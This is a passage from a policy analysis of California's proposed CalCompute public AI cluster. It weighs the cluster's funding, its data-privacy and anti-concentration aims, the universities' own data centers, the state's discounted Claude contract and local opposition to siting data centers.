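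Computing power might give a university laboratory more control, because the laboratory could train and keep its own models. The benefit to a business owner who feels helpless about AI is less clear. That person may not want to train a model and might get more from a law on how companies can use AI, or from a vote on a new data center. Romo's broader idea of letting communities help decide how California develops and uses AI could address that helplessness more directly, but it does not necessarily require a cluster.

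The group now also promotes CalCompute as a way to control sensitive data, a purpose that advocates did not emphasize in 2024. It argues in its appeal that small institutions find it expensive to handle health and student records under federal privacy laws, and that a public cluster could offer them stable terms without costly contracts. A rural clinic might value that more than computing power. But the cluster would have to meet the same laws, and its managers would need expensive security before accepting any medical records.

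The coalition's most ambitious argument is about civil liberties. After the Pentagon switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, the UC CalCompute Coalition wrote that the switch was possible "in a single afternoon" because three cloud providers and a few well-funded labs held all the infrastructure. The coalition said CalCompute was designed to break up this concentration. This is a strange example for a campaign against monopoly, because a customer who can replace a supplier in an afternoon benefits from competition. The coalition's real worry seems to be that if one company refuses to do something for the government, another will agree, which a state research cluster would not prevent.

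CalCompute's original advocates wanted it to do more than support testing. When Newsom signed SB 53, Teri Olle said in the Economic Security Project's press release that the state could now hold developers "accountable to the public interest", and that computing power would support innovations that serve the public. The agency's plan would advance the first aim but only part of the second. The network was still concerned about market power in April 2026. *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026), apparently from its California branch, cites the court ruling against Google's search monopoly and an article about four companies that control 67 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure.

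The same facility could serve both purposes, with little conflict between the two groups of users, if the state reserved 230 chips for safety work and paid for another 2,000 from the general budget. But the surcharge is the only funding source a state agency has proposed, and it would probably pay for a cluster too small to divide between the two uses.

### What California has built and bought meanwhile

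California's universities have begun building their own data centers, inewsource reported in November 2026 (*Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). These projects weaken the argument that academics will have no machines unless the state builds CalCompute, but they do little for anyone outside the campuses. CalCompute's appeal makes the same point about the University of California's existing systems, which connect its own researchers to powerful computers and leave others to rent from private companies. The state might get more for its money by paying universities to expand their new centers and admit outside users than by building a separate cluster.

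State agencies, meanwhile, have turned to a private supplier. StateScoop reports that in June 2026 Newsom announced a contract giving them access to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at a 50 percent discount. Three months earlier, he had ordered several agencies to give state employees access to vetted AI tools. The contract does that much faster than building a cluster would, and few public employees need to train a model for tasks like drafting letters or searching long documents.

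The discount may also benefit Anthropic. Once thousands of employees have learned to use Claude and departments have built it into their work, the state will find it harder to switch if the price rises. CalCompute could give the state more bargaining power by running open-weight models for some of the same tasks, even if most agencies kept using Claude. Anthropic is also subject to the safety law that the state enforces, and it would have to pay the proposed surcharge. Officials who rely on Claude every day may be a little slower to punish the company or order an emergency shutdown.

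Any new cluster will need a site, and data centers have become unpopular. In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first city in the country to ban them by popular vote, and only another ballot measure can overturn the ban, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026). In September, Newsom signed seven data center bills in one day. In *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, Ortiz (2026) interpreted this as a turn toward regulating the industry.

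A modest public cluster would be easier to place than a commercial one. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 2,000 chips would need 3 megawatts, about 0.3 percent of the power of a one-gigawatt data center. The University of California is also generally exempt from local land-use rules when it builds for educational purposes, so a city's ban might not stop it from putting CalCompute on a campus. But using that exemption over neighbors' objections would be a poor start for a project meant to give people more control over AI.
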